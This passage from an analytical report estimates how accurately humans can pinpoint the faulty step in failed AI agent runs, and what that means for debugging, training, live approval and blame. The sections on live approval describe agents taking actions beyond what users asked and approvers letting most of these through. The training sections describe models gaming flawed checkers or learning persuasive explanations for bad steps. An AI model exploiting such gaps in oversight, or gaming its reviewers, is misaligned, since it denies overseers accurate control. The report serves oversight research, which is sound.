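The upper limit requires only one assumption, that each failed run has exactly one right step. At most one of two reviewers who disagree can then be right, so their average accuracy is at most:

> 0.403 + 0.597/2 = (1 + 0.403)/2 ≈ 70%

At least 30% of the students' individual verdicts were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because accuracy reaches 70% only if one of the two reviewers is right in every disagreement, and both must be wrong about some logs.

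A more realistic figure needs three further assumptions:

1. All reviewers are equally accurate.
2. Their errors are independent, so a log that misleads one reviewer is no more likely than any other to mislead another.
3. Two reviewers who are both wrong never name the same step.

Two reviewers then agree only when both are right. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*², so *p* = √0.403 ≈ 63%. With 310 pairs of reviews, sampling error alone means *p* could be anywhere from 59% to 68%.

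The estimate would change little if one reviewer were more accurate than the other. If one were right 80% of the time and the other 50%, they would still agree in 40% of runs, and their average accuracy would be 65%. It also wouldn't change much if reviewers occasionally picked the same wrong step. If they did so in 30% of the cases where both were wrong, accuracy would be 59%.

Differences in difficulty between logs could matter more. If reviewers were right 85% of the time on half of the logs and 29% on the other half, they would again agree in 40% of runs, but their average accuracy would be only 57%.

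A bias that all reviewers share could make accuracy much lower, and it would not show up in the agreement figure. The upper limit on accuracy would fall from 70% to 60% if a quarter of the shared answers were wrong, and to 30% if all of them were. Zhang and colleagues warn that agreement between the students does not estimate the accuracy of the benchmark's final labels.

The same reasoning gives estimates for other questions about agent runs. The last row uses the agreement Rosset and colleagues measured on whether an agent had completed its task.

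| Question | Agreement | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which step, in the students' practice round | 24.7% | 62% | 50% |
| Which step, in the main round | 40.3% | 70% | 63% |
| Which role, in the main round | 66.1% | 83% | 78% to 81% |
| Did the agent succeed? | 79.6% | 90% | 88% |

The calculation for the last row differs slightly because two people who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer. The estimate for the role is a range because wrong answers match more often when there are fewer roles to choose from.

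If three reviewers were each right 63% of the time, a majority would pick the right step in about 70% of runs. But this gain also depends on all logs being equally hard. In the example with easy and hard logs, a majority would pick the right step in 57% of runs, the same as a single reviewer. Extra reviewers would increase the number of correct verdicts on the easy logs, where a single reviewer was usually right, and reduce it on the hard ones.

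### Marking an AI model against human labels

Developers test model reviewers by comparing their answers with human labels. If the labels come from one reviewer who is right 63% of the time, a model that always found the right step would score only 63%, because it would be marked wrong in every run where the human was wrong. A model that had learned the mistakes that human reviewers share could score higher.

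Zhang and colleagues' own method, RCTA, uses a language model to collect suspicious steps and check them against earlier instructions. It scored 23.5% when the researchers marked it against one randomly chosen student per log. A fairer benchmark is a second person, who would score about 40% on the same test. If RCTA's errors never matched the student's, its true accuracy would be about 0.235/0.635 = 37%, which is well above its score but well below the students' estimated 63%.

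Two experts settled the students' disagreements on these logs to produce the final labels. RCTA scored slightly lower against the final labels (21.8%) than against the students' own, and so did the five other methods in the comparison. More accurate labels should raise the score of any method that often finds the right step, so these scores provide no evidence that the final labels were much more accurate. The differences are small and could be due to chance, or models and individual students could tend to choose the same wrong steps.

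### Why most alarms would be false

A reviewer who checks every step of a run can raise more false alarms than correct flags, because nearly all the steps are fine. In a 156-step run with one bad step, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly flags 2% of good ones will raise, on average, 0.9 correct flags and 155 × 0.02 = 3.1 false alarms. Fewer than a quarter of the flags are right, although the reviewer judges 98% of the steps correctly. For half of the flags to be right, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one good step in 170.

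The problem gets worse when most runs contain no bad step. If only one run in ten has a bad step, one in 36 of the same reviewer's flags will be correct.

These rates are invented, but Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured real ones in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had stated. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, and only the earlier steps showed that the file contained raw invoice data. Each volunteer used one of four displays, three of which appear in the table. The last two columns are calculated here from the volunteers' decisions.

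| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Refusals that were right | The same, if 1 action in 100 were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 84% | 5% |
| The restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 84% | 5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 84% | 5% |

People with better information stopped many more unsafe actions but also refused more harmless ones, so a refusal was no more likely to be right. This hardly mattered in the experiment because unsafe actions were so common. If one action in 100 were unsafe, even people with the best display would refuse 18 or 19 harmless actions for every unsafe one they stopped. This assumes they would be as suspicious as the volunteers, but people who rarely see an unsafe action would probably refuse fewer actions of both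 kinds.

False alarms are a smaller problem when the reviewer looks for any error rather than the one that caused the failure. In the failed runs that Qi and colleagues' students judged step by step, all three students agreed that more than a quarter of the steps were wrong. With errors that common, about 95% of the flags raised by the hypothetical reviewer with the 90% and 2% rates would be correct.

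### Applying hospital evidence to agents

If trained Dutch analysts agree on 54% of root causes, the same formulas put their accuracy at no more than 77%, and at about 73% if their errors are independent. The estimates for the students reading agent logs are about ten points lower, a modest gap given that the analysts had an easier task.

Reviewers of AI agents and physicians reviewing medical care appear to agree to a similar degree when they judge single actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether each of 125 agent actions was risky, with a kappa of 0.52. The students in Qi and colleagues' study reached 0.54 on whether a step was wrong. Both figures are within the range for physicians who judged whether care had injured a patient, and slightly above the range for whether a death was preventable. Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so these figures show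 only that agreement does not differ greatly between the two groups.

People also seem to agree better on what an agent's action is than on whether it is a mistake, much as accident reviewers agree better on broad types of cause than on specific causes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labelled 120 software tools by what they can do, such as delete, send or spend, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.88.

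Agent logs have three advantages over patient files. Software can record every action, developers can often replay the run, and they can collect hundreds of runs of the same agent on the same task, whereas no two patients are alike.

But agent logs are long, and reviewers may understand them less well than physicians understand a colleague's records. A physician has usually done the same job as the colleague under review and knows what a sensible doctor would have done, while no reviewer has experience of working as a language model. Hospital reviewers can often consult a clinical guideline, but many agent tasks have no written standard beyond the user's request. Developers also replace models within months, so what a reviewer has learned about one model's typical mistakes may soon be out of date.

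None of the studies measured how much each difference matters. The biases probably carry over from patient files to agent logs, though the percentages don't, because the reviewers are human in both cases and usually know that the case ended badly. The ability to replay a run is the only difference that clearly gives reviewers of agent logs a large advantage. Without it, there is little reason to expect people to be more reliable on agent logs than on patient files.

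### A useful place to intervene

One objection to these estimates is that a supervisor doesn't need to find the true cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and is about to refund too much at step 40, stopping the refund prevents the loss. Two reviewers who name different steps may both have found a good place to intervene, in which case the 70% limit doesn't apply.

In Canale and Soulis's replay test of model reviewers, correcting less popular steps raised the agent's success rate nearly two thirds as much as correcting the step that most other models had chosen. If human reviewers are similar, one who misses the step that others name will often still name a step worth correcting.

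A supervisor who doesn't look for the cause must still judge whether the agent will recover without help, which is also hard. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,403 errors by agents that used desktop programs and websites. The agents fixed 725 of them (52%) unaided, often within a few steps. If a supervisor stepped in at every error, about half of those interruptions would therefore be unnecessary. Duan and colleagues advise intervening only where recovery is unlikely. Agents recovered from 55% of errors in the desktop collection and 33% in the web tasks, though different models did the two sets of tasks, and the web logs contained less evidence of whether an agent had recovered.

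Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, reran failed tasks with one thing changed, such as a stronger model, written instructions, or software that reported errors back to the agent and let it try again. In 59.7% of the comparisons, none of the tested changes led to success. Reporting errors back worked mainly when the failure had left a visible sign, such as an error message or a badly formatted answer. On one set of questions, it fixed 77% of failures with such a sign and 1% of the rest. These were changes to the whole system, so the results don't show how often correcting one well-chosen step would have worked.

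The objection is sound for a supervisor who wants to save the current run, but less helpful to a developer who wants to prevent the next failure, because stopping one refund does not teach the agent to read the policy. It does not help in deciding who was at fault.

### How much reliability each use needs

The five main uses of step-level review need very different levels of reliability:

| Use | What it needs | Do people reach it? |
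|---|---|---|
| Counting common faults over many runs | Errors that do not all lean the same way | Probably, for agents and broad types of fault |
| Debugging one run | A short list that usually contains a step worth fixing | Yes, if the developer can test the list |
| Training on step labels | Bad steps penalised more often than good ones, for every kind of step | Probably on average, but unknown for particular kinds |
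| Approving actions live | Nearly every dangerous action caught | No |
| Assigning blame or penalties | Near certainty about a single case | No |

#### Counting common faults

A developer who wants to know which agent in a team fails most often can tolerate many wrong verdicts. Suppose the planner causes 40% of failures, the web browser 25%, and three other agents the rest. If reviewers name the right agent 80% of the time and their errors fall evenly on the other four, the planner will get 35% of the blame and the browser 24%. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same, and about 200 failed runs are enough to detect it.

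A shared bias is more damaging. If reviewers wrongly blamed the browser for a fifth of the planner's failures and made no other errors, the browser would get 33% of the blame and the planner 32%. The developer would work on the wrong agent, and reviewing more runs would make the wrong answer look more certain. Replaying a small random sample of runs would be a good way to check for such a bias.

#### Debugging one run

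If two reviewers are each right 63% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one names the right step in 87% of runs. With the mixture of easy and hard logs described earlier, the figure is 74%. A developer who can test both suggestions will therefore usually find the fault, and disagreement between the reviewers is useful because it gives the developer a second step to test.

A developer who can't test the suggestions has to choose one, and that choice will be only as accurate as a single reviewer's. A model can suggest more candidates, but it may not be consistent either. When Zhang and colleagues ran RCTA three times on the same 30 logs, any two runs agreed on only 50% to 57% of the logs.

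#### Training on step labels

Whether a model can learn from unreliable labels depends mostly on the kind of error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common method of training language models by rewarding good answers. They describe the quality of the rewards with one number:

> *J* = share of good answers rewarded − share of bad answers rewarded

The theoretical model predicts that errors mainly slow learning if *J* is above zero, that training has no direction at zero, and that the trained model learns the wrong behaviour below zero. Experiments on programming tasks with random errors added to the rewards showed the same change of direction at zero.

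For step labels, *J* would be the share of bad steps that reviewers flag minus the share of good steps they flag. The invented reviewer who catches 90% of bad steps and flags 2% of good ones would have a *J* of 0.88, even though most of the flags are wrong. A reviewer who names one step per run and is right 63% of the time would have a *J* of about 0.63. Over many runs, a bad step is penalised much more often than a good one, so the rarity of bad steps does less harm in training than in live supervision. Rad and colleagues studied rewards for whole answers, though, so this extension to steps is untested.

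Reviewers can also have a *J* well above zero and still misjudge one kind of step. For example, they might flag 30% of harmless exploratory commands but only 20% of serious planning mistakes. The agent would then learn to avoid exploring sooner than it learned to plan.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that errors a model can learn to trigger do the most damage. In one experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained on correct rewards. Random errors usually did much less harm. One model scored 76% on a mathematics test when trained without errors and 72% when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, though another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

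An agent could learn what persuades human reviewers. For example, if they tend to accept steps that come with a confident explanation, the agent could learn to write confident explanations for bad steps.

Errors that match the model's own mistakes are also harmful. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used the model's own wrong answers as training labels. When half the labels were wrong, none of five newer training algorithms did better than the standard one. Step labels could have this problem if reviewers accept drafts from a model similar to the one being trained.

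In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those judges accepted or rejected whole answers, so their accuracy can't be compared with the 63% for naming one step out of 156, which is much harder to get right by guessing.

Some experiments have tested errors in judgments about individual steps, though on simpler tasks than most agents do:

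- Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, studied automatic labels for steps in mathematical reasoning. A program continued the solution eight times from each step and called the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. Only 61% to 67% of these labels matched human ones, partly because the model often repaired a wrong step later. A model trained on the automatic labels scored 30.4 out of 100 at finding errors. After the researchers removed successes that depended on such repairs and corrected the labels that the model confidently disputed, the score rose to 57.4.
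- *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft by comparing attempts at each step. When the researchers reversed a random 25% of the comparisons, the score of one training method fell from 262 to 70. A version that also learned to predict the final result was unaffected. Errors confined to close calls did almost no harm to either.
- *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained a model to find wrong steps from labels that only told it whether each whole solution was correct. The researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones that they still labelled as correct, and the model kept 96% of its original score.

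The last result is encouraging because people judge whole runs more reliably than steps. A developer could collect human judgments of outcomes and use a model to estimate which steps tend to lead to failure.

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on both outcomes and step labels. The agent reads its own finished run and lists its errors, and the training method penalises the steps where they occurred. The total penalty is always smaller than the reward for success, so a wrong diagnosis can't make a failed run score higher than a successful one.

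To check the diagnoses, the researchers ranked the steps of each failed run by penalty and compared the ranking with the decisive step an AI judge had chosen. The average score was 0.49, where 1 means the decisive step always came first and 0.5 means it always came second. A random ranking scored 0.27. Despite this imprecision, the agent trained with the penalties completed 10 percentage points more household tasks in a text-based game than an agent that started from the same model and learned without them. It did slightly worse on short search tasks. Imprecise step labels can therefore still help, at least when outcomes limit the damage they can do.

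Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how errors in checking agents' work affect training, so it is unknown how much an agent would pick up human biases in judging steps.

#### Approving actions live

A person who approves an agent's actions in advance does not have to find a cause. But an unsafe action may be impossible to undo, so the share of unsafe actions that get through matters most. Even with Hossain and colleagues' best display, people approved 24% of them. At that rate, if an agent attempted ten unsafe actions, the chance of stopping them all would be about 6%.

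People may do worse in ordinary use. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group wrote rules in advance, such as never deleting anything. They mostly chose "ask me" instead of "allow" or "never", and then approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. The group stopped about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people who had to approve every action. Some participants may have been happy with the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

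Outside experiments, many people stop checking what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, sometimes because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

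Live approval can still be worthwhile for a few actions with serious consequences. If one action in 100 is unsafe, people will refuse 18 or 19 harmless actions for each unsafe one they stop. That is worthwhile if the unsafe action would wipe a company's database, but not if it would send a slightly wrong calendar invitation. Since people agree well on what a tool can do, a developer could require approval only for certain types of action, such as deletions and payments.

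Software can handle some of the remaining checks. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. When it could block actions, the share of test cases in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43% to 5%. The monitor works only for restrictions that a program can check, but fatigue doesn't affect it as it does human reviewers.

#### Assigning blame

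A penalty usually depends on one verdict about one case, so errors can't average out. There is no agreed standard of certainty for blaming someone for an agent's failure, but 95% would be reasonable where a company could lose a contract or an employee could lose a job. Reviewers working alone fall well short of that. The students' figures imply that at least 30% of verdicts on the step and 17% of verdicts on the role are wrong, even if all the other assumptions are favourable.

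Agreement between two independent reviewers would be stronger evidence. If two wrong answers matched only 10% of the time, a step that both reviewers named would be the right one 96% of the time. If wrong answers matched 30% of the time, the figure would be 88%. But two reviewers agree in only 40% of runs, so most runs would remain unsettled. The calculation also leaves out shared bias. Reviewers nearly always know how much harm was done and who was closest to it, which can bias them in the same direction, and adding more reviewers would not remove that bias.

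Replay would give better evidence about the cause. It could show, for example, that a customer would have received the right refund if a supplier's tool had returned the correct price. But blame also depends on contracts and duties, such as whether the supplier had promised accurate prices. Reviewers could therefore agree on which step caused the bad outcome and still not know whom to penalise.
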